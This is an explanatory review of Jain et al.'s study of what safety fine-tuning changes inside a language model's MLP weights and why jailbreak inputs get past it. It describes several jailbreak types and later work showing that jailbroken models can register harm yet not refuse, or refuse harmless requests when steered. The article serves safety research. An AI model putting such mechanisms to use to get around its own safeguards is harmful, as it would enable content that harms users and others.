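# The null-space finding on safety fine-tuning (Jain et al., 2024)

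## What did the study ask, and how did it build a model small enough to answer?

The null-space finding concerns safety fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns to refuse unsafe requests and still follow safe ones. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that this stage makes a small change to the model's weights. The change acts mainly on unsafe inputs, pushing their activations (the vectors of numbers a model computes at each layer) in directions the old weights barely used. It had little effect on successful jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained model to do what it should refuse.

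Samyak Jain did the research during an internship at Five AI. Ekdeep Singh Lubana was at the University of Michigan and Harvard, and the other five authors came from Five AI, the University of Oxford and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. An early version, *What Makes Safety Fine-tuning Methods Safe?*, appeared at a workshop in Vienna in July 2024. Jain and colleagues presented the full paper that December in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

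Jain and colleagues asked what mechanism a model learns from safety fine-tuning and how jailbreaks get round it. Both questions are hard to answer on a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what its safety training covered and rarely get a copy from just before that training began. So the team invented a small artificial language with its own notion of an unsafe request, trained small models on it from scratch, and checked some of the results on Llama, Meta's family of full-size models. Their conference slides say that a tightly controlled setting can help "generate plausible hypotheses", and it is fair to judge the work by that standard.

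### Three stages of training, three ways to do the last

A language model usually goes through three stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Instruction fine-tuning then teaches it to carry out the instruction in its input. After these two stages, the model will try to follow any instruction it has the ability to carry out. Safety fine-tuning teaches it not to follow some of them.

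All three stages adjust the same weights, most of which are in the model's stacked transformer blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, followed by two MLP layers, which process each position separately. Each MLP layer here is a single weight matrix. Leaving out bias terms, the two layers turn an input vector $x$ into $\bar{W}\,\mathrm{GELU}(Wx)$, where GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero. The block adds the result to the running vector that passes from block to block. Most of the study concerns $W$, the first matrix.

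Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety fine-tuning. Each works from examples that pair an input $x$ with a preferred answer $y^p$ and, for two of the methods, a less preferred answer $y^l$. On an unsafe request the preferred answer is the refusal and the other is compliance; on a safe request they swap. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, so a low loss means a likely answer. Write $f_\theta$ for the model in training and $f_{\mathrm{IT}}$ for the frozen instruction-tuned model it started as. Averaged over the data, the objectives are:

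- Supervised safety fine-tuning (SSFT): minimise $\ell(f_\theta(x), y^p)$.
- Unlearning: minimise $\ell(f_\theta(x), y^p) - \gamma\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y^l)$.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO): maximise $\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(f_{\mathrm{IT}}(x), y^p) - \ell(f_\theta(x), y^p)] - \gamma\,[\ell(f_{\mathrm{IT}}(x), y^l) - \ell(f_\theta(x), y^l)]\big)$.

SSFT trains the model to imitate good answers. Unlearning adds a push away from bad ones, and with $\gamma$ at zero it is the same as SSFT. In DPO, the first bracket measures how much likelier the good answer has become since the start of safety training, and the second does the same for the bad answer. The function $\sigma$ maps the weighted difference to the range from 0 to 1. The usual form of DPO, given in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), has one constant $\beta$ for both brackets.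 Jain and colleagues tuned the two weights separately, looking for values that brought accuracy close to 100% on both safe and unsafe requests. They chose a $\gamma$ of 0.1 or 0.01 for unlearning, depending on the learning rate, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 with a $\gamma$ of 0.01 or 0.002 for DPO. The push away from the bad answer therefore has at most a tenth of the weight of the pull towards the good one. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method that DPO simplifies.

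### What researchers already believed

By early 2024 fine-tuning had a reputation for being shallow. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), on which Jain and Lubana were also lead authors, trained small models to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them to count one particular letter. In the fine-tuning data, that letter's count was always, or often, one more than another's, which gave the models a shortcut. Models pre-trained on very few examples of the new letter used the shortcut, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons then restored much of the old counting skill. The team called such a thin, local change a "wrapper". They saw something similar in models that write children's stories. Models fine-tuned to leave out plot twists relearned them within 30 to 300 steps of further training,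 faster than models that had never been trained on twists.

Lee and colleagues reached a related view with GPT2-medium, a small but real language model. DPO cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet all the weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values, so their directions barely changed. The neurons that promote toxic words were still there, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that steered activations away from them. When the researchers multiplied the weights that trigger just seven of these neurons by ten, the score rose back to 0.458.

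Jain, Kirk and their co-authors found the change concentrated in a few late components, whereas Lee and colleagues found it spread thinly over many layers. Lee's group suspected that DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model explains the difference. Later evidence favours a spread-out change, at least for DPO. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, and again found that the MLP weights had hardly changed. But when they set the 256 most toxicity-aligned neurons to their post-DPO activity, they reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons.

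"Hardly moved" describes the size of a change, and a tiny change can still run in many directions at once. Counting those directions is harder than it sounds. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes a count on which a fine-tuning update used 97% of the directions open to it. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model scored 99.6%, so the 97% alone is not good evidence that fine-tuning made a very diffuse change.

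Lee and colleagues offered their result as an explanation for jailbreaks, since the toxic machinery survives and something can switch it back on. But they tested this by editing the weights, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input. Jain, Lubana and their co-authors wanted to follow jailbreak inputs through a mechanism found inside a safety-trained model, which nobody had done.

### An artificial language with unsafe requests in it

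The language is based on splitting a request into an operator and an operand. In "Design a bomb", the operator is *design* and the operand is *a bomb*. Neither makes the request unsafe by itself, since designing a cycle is fine and so is giving the history of bombs.

Each operand is a string of 15 to 25 tokens generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with short sequences of lower-level symbols. Generation starts from a root symbol and applies a randomly chosen rule to each symbol until only ordinary tokens remain. These replacements form a tree with six levels, and every applicable rule is equally likely.

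Each of the twelve operators is a single symbol that stands for a one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary onto itself, so no two tokens turn into the same one. Every request has two operators, which apply in turn, so the correct output for a string $T$ is $f_j(f_i(T))$, which has the same length as $T$. The team used two operators so that it could later build jailbreaks that mix a safe task with an unsafe one.

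With this setup alone, a model could learn a lookup table from single tokens to single tokens and ignore everything around them. To prevent that, Jain and colleagues used four grammars in pre-training and gave the same operator symbol a different mapping in each, so the model has to identify the grammar from the surrounding string. Safety fine-tuning uses only the first grammar.

Safety enters at the third level of the tree. The authors divided the symbols there into a "safe-dominant" group and an "unsafe-dominant" group, and an operand belongs to whichever group it grew from. (Level two would have left too few symbols to make the task interesting, and lower levels give strings that are too short.) Ten of the twelve operators take part in safety fine-tuning. With a safe-dominant operand eight of them are safe and two unsafe; with an unsafe-dominant operand it is the other way round. Since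 the smaller sets nest inside the larger ones, the ten must divide like this:

| Number of operators | With a safe-dominant operand | With an unsafe-dominant operand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe | safe |
| 6 | safe | unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe |

So safety depends on the pair for six of the ten operators. For the other four, the operator alone determines it, much as "poison" would in English. The model's task is easier still because the two operators in an ordinary request come from the same set, both safe or both unsafe, so one always-unsafe operator is enough to identify the whole request as unsafe. The operand matters only when both operators belong to the middle row. If the draws are uniform, this happens in a little over half of the unsafe requests with unsafe-dominant operands and in none of those with safe-dominant ones.

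In one of the paper's examples of a safe request, the operators are an opening bracket and a pound sign. The operand has 24 tokens and begins 2n, 2o, 2p. The correct output also has 24 tokens and begins 2p, 2q, 2n. In safety fine-tuning, this output is the preferred answer and a refusal is the less preferred one.

Two operators from the middle row, followed by a string generated from an unsafe-dominant symbol, make an unsafe request. The instruction-tuned model translates that string as accurately as any other. Safety fine-tuning changes the right answer to a "null" token, the letter *a*, at every position of the output, and the accurate translation becomes the answer to avoid. SSFT only trains the model to produce the *a*'s, while unlearning and DPO also train it not to produce the translation.

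### The model and its training

The models use minGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact public version of the GPT design, and have about three million parameters. Each model has six blocks with six attention heads per block. The running vector has 192 numbers, which the first MLP layer in each block expands to 768 and the second reduces back to 192.

Pre-training and instruction fine-tuning were one continuous run of 100,000 steps. The model mostly learned to predict operand strings at first, and the training mix then shifted steadily towards predicting outputs, because a gradual transition made training more stable. The run took a little over eight hours on a single graphics card, and since Jain and colleagues published their code, a student could repeat it. Safety fine-tuning added 10,000 steps at a learning rate of either $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for the first run. Using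 three methods at two rates produced six safety-trained models, all starting from the same kind of instruction-tuned model.

The six models perform almost identically on test sets of 1,000 new requests. They translate safe requests with 98.6% to 99.9% accuracy and produce the null token on 99.6% to 100% of unsafe ones. Someone who tested them only on ordinary requests would conclude that all six are safe.

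### What the control is worth

The main advantage of building a small model is a clean before-and-after pair. Subtracting the weights of the instruction-tuned model from those of the safety-trained one leaves $\Delta W$, which contains only the effect of safety fine-tuning. This subtraction isn't possible for Llama-2, because Meta never officially released a version with instruction tuning alone. Jain et al. also know the label of every request for certain and can generate as many jailbreaks of a given type as they like.

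Researchers still work this way. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two copying tasks, then fine-tuned them to answer one of the tasks with a refusal token. When one task had dominated early pre-training, the models mostly refused only the task they were trained to refuse. When pre-training had mixed the tasks evenly, refusals spread to the permitted task, because both tasks used the same attention pathway and refusal training built on the existing pathway. The comparison took a hundred training runs for each order of pre-training, which would be impractical with a commercial model. The result also raises a doubt about the earlier study, because Jain and colleagues used a single pre-training recipe, and a different order might have left their models with different internals for safety fine-tuning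 to work on.

The controlled setup loses the most realism in its refusals. It represents all of them with one repeated letter, on the grounds that real models also refuse in stock phrases. But real refusals often give reasons, and the reasons affect what the model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in safety data from the rationale, and reports that training on rationales alone reduced false refusals with little loss of safety, while boilerplate statements encouraged models to rely on superficial cues. The artificial language has only boilerplate refusals, and it gives every unsafe request the same answer. Training a network to map thousands of different inputs to one output would probably cluster their activations, whether or not the inputs have anything to do with harm.

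Jain et al. labeled certain branches of a grammar "unsafe" after pre-training, and no string in the pre-training data hints at that label. A full-size model has been trained on a lot of text about bombs and poisons before it is taught to refuse, so its safety training can draw on a distinction it has already learned. The three-million-parameter model has to learn both which inputs are unsafe and how to respond to them in the same 10,000 steps.

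## What does safety fine-tuning change inside the model?

Describing exactly what those 10,000 steps changed takes some linear algebra. The precise terms matter because the paper's abstract uses one of them loosely, in a way that suggests a different mechanism.

### Four spaces and a worked example

A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns turns an input of $n$ numbers into an output of $m$ numbers. Its column space is the set of all outputs it can produce. Its left null space is the set of directions at right angles to every one of those outputs, so $W$ can never produce an output in these directions. The row space contains the input directions that affect the output, and the null space contains the input directions that $W$ sends to zero.

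The singular value decomposition expresses $W$ as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. An input along the unit vector $v_i$ (a right singular vector) comes out along the unit vector $u_i$ (a left singular vector), scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The $u_i$ with nonzero singular values span the column space, and the matching $v_i$ span the row space.

Suppose $W$ sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y, 0)$. Its column space is the plane where the third coordinate is zero, its left null space is the third axis, and its null space contains only the zero vector. Now let safety fine-tuning add an update $\Delta W$ that sends $(x, y)$ to $(0, 0, 2y)$. A safe input $(1, 0)$ still goes to $(1, 0, 0)$ because it lies in the null space of $\Delta W$. An unsafe input $(0, 1)$ used to go to $(0, 1, 0)$ and now goes to $(0, 1, 2)$. The update moves this output along the third axis, a direction the old weights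 could not produce.

The abstract says that safety fine-tuning aligns unsafe inputs "into its weights' null space", but the equations in the paper's body use the null space of the transpose, $W^\top$, which is the left null space of $W$. Read literally, the abstract would mean that the layer sends unsafe inputs to zero, and that the model refuses because information about the request is lost. That reading doesn't fit the dimensions, because the first MLP layer's outputs have 768 numbers, while the vectors in its null space are inputs with 192.

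In their slides, Jain and colleagues use the term "null space projection", but "projection" can also mislead. Projecting a vector onto a space discards everything outside that space, whereas here the old output remains and something is added to it, as when $(0, 1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1, 2)$. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that the neurons promoting toxic words in GPT2-medium remained after DPO.

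### Safe and unsafe inputs form clusters

Jain and colleagues began with the activations that leave the first MLP layer after the GELU. They averaged these over safe inputs to get a centre $\mu^S$ and over unsafe inputs to get a centre $\mu^U$. An input $x$ with activation $a(x)$ then gets the score

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x) - \mu^U\|_2 - \|a(x) - \mu^S\|_2,$$

which is positive if the input lies nearer the safe centre and negative if it lies nearer the unsafe one. After safety fine-tuning the average scores of the two groups moved apart, most clearly in the deeper blocks. The gap was wider for DPO and unlearning than for SSFT, and wider at the higher learning rate.

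A gap in $\tau$ is fairly weak evidence of clustering, since any two labelled groups with different averages will show one. The k-means algorithm is a better check because it groups points without seeing the labels. In the later layers, its two groups matched the safe and unsafe inputs, again most clearly for DPO and unlearning.

The unsafe cluster also changed shape. In the sixth and last block of the model trained with DPO at the higher learning rate, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's total variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster's top direction. The unsafe cluster became steadily more elongated during training, while the safe cluster roughly kept its shape.

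The three-coordinate example suggests why this might happen. Unsafe inputs with different values of $y$ are pushed by different amounts along the same axis, which stretches their cluster in that direction. This is only an interpretation, but it fits what the team found in the weights.

### The direction of the change

To find out what separates the clusters, the team examined $\Delta W$ in the first MLP layer of the last two blocks. They first had to decide which output directions the old weights used. They took the smallest number $r$ of singular directions that satisfies

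$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.99\,\|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared singular values. They treated the span of $u_1, \dots, u_r$ as the column space and everything at right angles to it as the left null space. Let $P$ be the projection onto that column space and $\tilde{u}$ a left singular vector of $\Delta W$, that is, one of the update's own output directions. Its score is

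$$\sin\theta = \|\tilde{u} - P\tilde{u}\|_2.$$

A score of 0 means that the old weights already produced output in this direction, and a score of 1 means that they produced none. In the worked example, the update's only output direction is the third axis, which scores 1.

Jain and colleagues plot the scores, describe them as "very large", and conclude from them that $\Delta W$ and $W$ are "nearly orthogonal". The scores rose gradually during training. For comparison, the team also did ordinary instruction fine-tuning, with no null tokens in the data, and that update scored lower.

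The paper doesn't report what a random direction would score, but the layer's shape is enough to calculate it. $W$ has 768 rows and 192 columns, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 output dimensions, and its left null space has at least 576 dimensions. With 576, a random direction has on average $576/768 = 0.75$ of its squared length in the left null space and scores about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. About 95% of random directions would score between 0.84 and 0.89. The 99% rule can only raise this chance level, by keeping fewer directions. If it kept 150 instead of 192, the chance level would be 0.90.

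So an update with no aim at all would also look "nearly orthogonal" to the old weights. The evidence has to come from the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which faces the same chance level. That comparison does favour the paper's claim, though it leaves two explanations open:

- Safety fine-tuning may seek out unused directions, in which case its scores should stand well above 0.87.
- Ordinary fine-tuning may reuse the old directions while safety fine-tuning is close to indifferent, in which case the safety scores should sit near 0.87 and the ordinary ones below it.

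There is some reason to take the second seriously. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that ordinary supervised fine-tuning tends to disturb the strongest directions of the original weights. But its method defines those directions on the input side, so the parallel with output directions is loose.

Besides the refusals, the baseline also differs from safety fine-tuning in how much it taught the model. The instruction-tuned model already followed instructions accurately, so more of the same training taught it little, whereas safety fine-tuning taught it a new behaviour. A stricter control would teach the model something equally new with varied answers, such as a thirteenth operator. Without such a control, the result may come from learning any new behaviour, or from learning one fixed reply, rather than from safety training in particular.

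Later work partly supports this worry. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* describes DPO runs on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, some with real preferences and one with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The swapped run learned no preference, picking the better answer in 51% of new pairs, compared with 65% for a real run. Yet the main output directions of its update overlapped with the real run's by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two real runs with different random seeds. Unrelated directions would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. The experiment did not measure the left null space, and its preference training was fairly mild, but it shows that an update can have a distinctive geometry that depends very little on the preference being taught.

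### The second MLP layer

Jain and colleagues report the same pattern in the second MLP layer of each block, but it means something different there. This layer's weight matrix has 192 rows and 768 columns. If all 192 of its singular values are above zero, it can produce every possible output, and its left null space contains only zero. In that case, the "null space" defined by the 99% rule consists of the weakest output directions, which together account for at most 1% of the sum of the squared singular values. The layer already produced weak outputs in these directions before fine-tuning, so an update along them strengthens something it could already do.

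The chance level is also lower here than in the first layer. If the rule sets aside $d$ directions, a random direction scores about $\sqrt{d/192}$, which is 0.23 for $d = 10$ and 0.50 for $d = 48$. A high score would be harder to get by luck, so it could be better evidence than a high score in the first layer. Its strength depends on $d$, which the paper does not report.

A direction can also be new to one layer without being new to the model, because attention modules and other blocks write to the same running vector. After the first layer, the GELU and the second matrix transform whatever $\Delta W$ has added. The second matrix has a large null space of its own (at least 576 of its 768 input dimensions), so it could discard part of what $\Delta W$ added.

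Because a single-layer analysis might not carry over to the whole network, Jain and colleagues also collected the activations of many inputs before and after safety fine-tuning. They measured the angle by which the new activations left the space spanned by the old ones. This angle was larger for unsafe activations than for safe ones, and it grew with depth. This is better evidence that the change is selective, because safe and unsafe inputs pass through the same layers and get the same test. However, the angle was largest for the directions with the smallest singular values, so the main directions of the unsafe activations had turned less than the minor ones.

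### Which inputs trigger the change

An update can point in a new direction and still move every input equally. To see which inputs it moves, the team took the activation $a$ entering the first MLP layer at the last token of the operand, where the model is about to produce its first output token. They scaled it to length one and computed

$$\sigma_i v_i^\top a$$

for the top 15 right singular vectors of $\Delta W$, with $\sigma_i$ now standing for the singular values of $\Delta W$. Each value is the size of the push that the input receives through one direction. In the worked example the only such direction is $(0, 1)$, with a singular value of 2, so the safe input gets 0 and the unsafe input gets 2.

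In the sixth block, values were close to zero for safe inputs and clearly larger for unsafe ones. Most of the response was concentrated in a few top directions, and it was stronger for DPO and at the higher learning rate. As training went on, the response along the top direction grew for unsafe inputs but stayed low for safe ones. The plotted values are averages of signed numbers, so large positive and negative values could cancel out, but the team also measured the total length $\|\Delta W a\|$, which was larger for unsafe inputs. A subset of neurons lined up closely with the top direction and contributed most to that length.

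Part of this result follows from how training works. In plain gradient descent, each example changes $W$ by a multiple of $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. The input directions of $\Delta W$ are therefore built from the activations of training examples, weighted by how wrong the model was on them. At the start of safety fine-tuning the model already translated safe requests correctly, so nearly all of the error came from unsafe ones. (Jain and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, so the argument is only approximate.)

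The update's strong response to unsafe inputs is therefore expected. Its near-zero response to safe inputs is more informative, because it means that by the sixth block their activations have little in common with the activations that drive the update. Earlier blocks, which fine-tuning also changed, may have caused some of this separation.

### Sensitivity to small changes

The last measurement concerns the whole model. Local Lipschitzness is how strongly the output reacts to a small change in one particular input:

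$$\mathrm{Lip}(x) = \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's highest logit at the end of the operand, which is the raw score of the most likely next token. After safety fine-tuning, this value fell for unsafe inputs and rose for safe ones. The fall was larger for DPO and unlearning than for SSFT.

Jain and colleagues attribute the fall for unsafe inputs to the lack of variety in refusals, which seems right. But then we can learn little about safety itself from the fall, since a model trained to reply *a* to any broad category of strings would probably show it too. The rise for safe inputs is harder to explain. A safe request may now sit closer to a boundary, since changing an operator can turn the correct answer from a translation into a refusal.

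Using the gradient of a raw logit adds some uncertainty. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies with the input, the gradient of the top logit changes even though the model's behaviour does not. The gradient of a log-probability would avoid this problem.

### Turning the change up and down

All four measurements are observations of a trained model. Jain and colleagues also intervened, by replacing $W$ with

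$$W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

for ten values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.5. At 0 this gives the instruction-tuned weights and at 1 the safety-tuned ones. Values above 1 go further in the same direction than training did. In the three-coordinate example the unsafe input moves to $(0, 1, 2\alpha)$ while the safe one never moves.

As $\alpha$ grew, the clusters moved further apart, a single direction dominated the unsafe cluster more, and the gap in local Lipschitzness widened. For SSFT, values of $\alpha$ above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks with very little loss of accuracy on safe requests. The team did not see this with DPO or unlearning. SSFT was the weakest of the three methods, so perhaps its training moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. Adding a $\Delta W$ from one of the stronger methods to an SSFT model also improved its resistance while preserving its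 accuracy on safe requests.

The intervention supports a causal claim about $\Delta W$. The two endpoints are not evidence for that claim, because they are the old and new weights by definition. The extrapolation to $\alpha = 1.5$ is more informative, since training never produced those weights and an update that mixed safety with other changes might well have damaged the model there.

The intervention cannot confirm that the unused output directions are responsible, because it scales every part of $\Delta W$ together. One test, which Jain and colleagues do not report, would be to split the update into $P\,\Delta W$, the part the old weights could already express, and $(I - P)\,\Delta W$, the part in the left null space, and then add each to $W$ separately. If the paper's account is right, the second part alone should produce most of the refusals.

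### In what sense is the change minimal?

According to the abstract, safety fine-tuning methods "minimally transform MLP weights". That could mean the update $\Delta W$ has a small norm relative to the old weights, uses few directions, or changes few individual weights. Jain and colleagues give no figure for any of these. They needed the effective number of directions in $\Delta W$ for their second measurement but do not offer it as evidence of minimality. In their conclusion, they instead present the results as consistent with earlier papers that called fine-tuning a minimal change.

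The distinctions matter because an update can be minimal in one sense and nearly maximal in another. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after training. In Tulu 3 8B, which is based on Llama 3.1, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged. Yet the update matrices averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so the changes spanned nearly every available direction. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in the models the paper examined. If the same contrast holds in the small models, SSFT and DPO would not be minimal in the same sense.

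Rounding can inflate the count of unchanged weights. In early runs for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed because the 16-bit number format rounded small updates away. Mukherjee and colleagues also worked with 16-bit models, so rounding may account for part of their figure.

A small update can also have a large effect. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports that a random update the same size as the real post-training update cut a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

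Jain and colleagues measure how selective the weight update $\Delta W$ is. It acts through a few input directions and barely affects safe requests, however large the update is, so "selective" would have been a better word for the abstract.

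## Why do jailbreak inputs get past the change?

A selective update has a weakness: it may not respond to an unsafe request that looks unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, all of which exist only in the artificial language:

- **Mixed operators.** One operator is safe with the given operand and the other is unsafe. In safety fine-tuning, both always came from the same set.
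- **Mixed operands.** The grammar starts from a common ancestor of the safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant symbols, so the string contains material from both groups. The operators are safe with one group and unsafe with the other.
- **Unseen operators.** The attack uses one of the two operators that safety fine-tuning left out. Each of these performs the same mapping as one of the other ten, so the model can already carry it out.
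- **Optimised embeddings.** An attacker with full access to the model appends one to ten vectors to the operand and adjusts them over ten gradient steps to make the translation more likely.

Mixed operators and mixed operands simulate prompts that combine a harmful task with a harmless one. Unseen operators simulate requests in a language that safety training did not cover.

### How often the attacks work

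The table shows the percentage of output tokens that match the translation, for models trained at the higher of the two learning rates ("medium" in the paper).

| Input | Unlearning | DPO | SSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unsafe request | 5.0 | 11.8 | 51.6 |
| Mixed operators | 27.1 | 31.5 | 88.1 |
| Mixed operands | 98.3 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Unseen operators | 98.5 | 96.1 | 100 |

Jain and colleagues cite these results as evidence that DPO and unlearning make jailbreaks and adversarial attacks harder to craft. This is clearly true for mixed operators, but against the other two types, DPO and unlearning gain less than four percentage points over SSFT. They report no comparable figure for optimised embeddings. Training at the lower learning rate did slightly better against unseen operators, with 92.3% for unlearning and 93.6% for DPO.

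Mixed operators are probably weaker attacks than mixed operands because they often leave in place a strong sign that the request is unsafe. With a safe-dominant operand, the unsafe operator must be one of the two that are always unsafe, which appeared in training only in requests the model had to refuse. Mixed operands come with operators that are safe in some requests and unsafe in others, so only the operands can indicate whether to refuse, and they conflict. The labelling rule doesn't cover such strings, and the researchers chose to count a translation as a successful attack.

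The scoring is also puzzling because, on ordinary unsafe requests, the SSFT model produces the null token 99.8% of the time but scores 51.6% for translation. Those two figures can't describe the same outputs. Perhaps the team measured translation by giving the model the correct output so far and asking only for the next token. A model that would refuse on its own might then continue a translation already under way. Outputs average about 20 tokens, so a model that got only the first one wrong would still score about 95%. If the scoring worked this way, a score of 96% doesn't prove that the model would comply unaided.

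### The explanation

To explain the attacks, Jain and colleagues repeated their earlier measurements on jailbreak inputs. The activations lay closer to the safe cluster than those of ordinary unsafe requests did, and k-means separated them poorly from safe ones. The model's sensitivity to small changes also moved towards its level for safe inputs. $\Delta W$ hardly responded to the jailbreak inputs, and with mixed operands its response along its main input directions was about the same as for safe requests. Jailbreak inputs resembled safe ones more with mixed operands and unseen operators than with mixed operators, and the resemblance grew as the number of optimised embeddings rose from one to ten.

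In the three-coordinate example, the update adds $2y$ to the third coordinate. Suppose a jailbreak input is $(0.95, 0.31)$, which is about as long as the safe input $(1, 0)$ and the unsafe input $(0, 1)$ but points mostly in the safe direction. Its output is $(0.95, 0.31, 0.62)$, whereas the unsafe input's output has a third coordinate of 2. If we treat the safe and unsafe outputs as the centres of their clusters, the jailbreak output lies 0.69 from the safe centre and 1.81 from the unsafe one, so its $\tau$ is about 1.1, on the safe side. If later layers trigger a refusal only when the third coordinate exceeds 1, the model carries out the request, even though the second coordinate still contains the 0.31 that marks the input as partly unsafe.

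### How good is the evidence?

The choice of inputs weakens the argument. According to the paper's main text, the analysis covers only successful attacks, meaning inputs that the model went on to translate. A model computes its output from its activations, so any two inputs it translates should produce similar activations, at least in the last blocks. We would therefore expect similarity in blocks five and six however the attack got past the earlier blocks. Finding the earliest block at which successful and failed attacks diverge would be more informative.

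According to an appendix, however, the team used all 1,000 test inputs of each type. That would remove the selection problem but create another, because an attack type that succeeds more often has more translated inputs in its average. Its average would therefore lie nearer the safe cluster even if its individual successes were no closer than a weaker attack's.

The evidence is also mostly correlational. The scaling experiment showed that the weight change affects how well attacks work, and attack success fell gradually as the team moved an SSFT model's weights towards those of an unlearning model. But neither result shows that a particular jailbreak succeeds *because* $\Delta W$ fails to respond to it. One could test this by imposing the missing response on a jailbreak input and checking whether the model then refuses. Jain and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

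The sensitivity distributions for jailbreaks shift towards those for safe inputs but don't fully merge with them. This fits the example, in which the jailbreak is closer to the safe input but not identical to it. The abstract's claim that the model processes a jailbreak "as if it were safe" is therefore too strong, even for the small model.

### Registering harm without refusing

Larger models add a complication because they can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests, and that adding this "refusal direction" makes it refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this direction is different from the model's representation of harmfulness.

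The researchers studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. Chat software adds a few closing tokens after the user's words. When the researchers deleted those tokens, the models refused harmful instructions much less often, which suggested that refusal forms there. So they compared activations at the end of the instruction with activations at the end of the whole input. They used two reference clusters, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, much as $\tau$ does.

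At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted still lay nearer the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay nearer the harmless one. At the end of the input, requests instead clustered by whether the model accepted or refused them.

The difference between the cluster centres at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless request's activations makes the model refuse, so refusals alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal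 direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

This experiment also addresses a counterargument that the researchers raise in their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The model may comply with some harmful requests because it misjudges them, and the clusters at the end of the input would then still reflect its judgment of harmfulness, even though that judgment is wrong. But if the refusal direction carried this judgment, adding it should have changed the model's answer to the question about harm.

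A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, since the model has answered the question. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional label for whatever promotes words of refusal. The objection affects the name more than the main result. The harmfulness direction makes a model decline an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" to the question about harm, so it can't simply be promoting one word.

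Zhao and colleagues found that refusal signals were low overall for jailbreaks, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for *some* kinds. Their conference slides omit this qualification and present jailbroken prompts in general as ones the model identifies as harmful. Results from their detector, Latent Guard, support the more cautious version. It classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster it falls into. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. In the remaining quarter of cases, Latent Guard found no usable sign of harm.

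### Following the signal through the model

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) looks more closely at where the signal weakens. It pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, puts both into identical roleplay settings, and measures the difference between their average activations. Across three model families, the difference stayed strong over the request but shrank at the tokens that open the reply.

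This study also includes two tests missing from Jain and colleagues' account. Where the data allowed, it compared roleplay that removed a refusal with roleplay that failed to, and found that the signal at the start of the reply was weaker when the refusal had gone. When the researchers added the lost part of the signal back to the activations at that point, refusals returned, which is causal evidence that the lost part matters. However, this signal is a difference between activations, not the response of a weight update.

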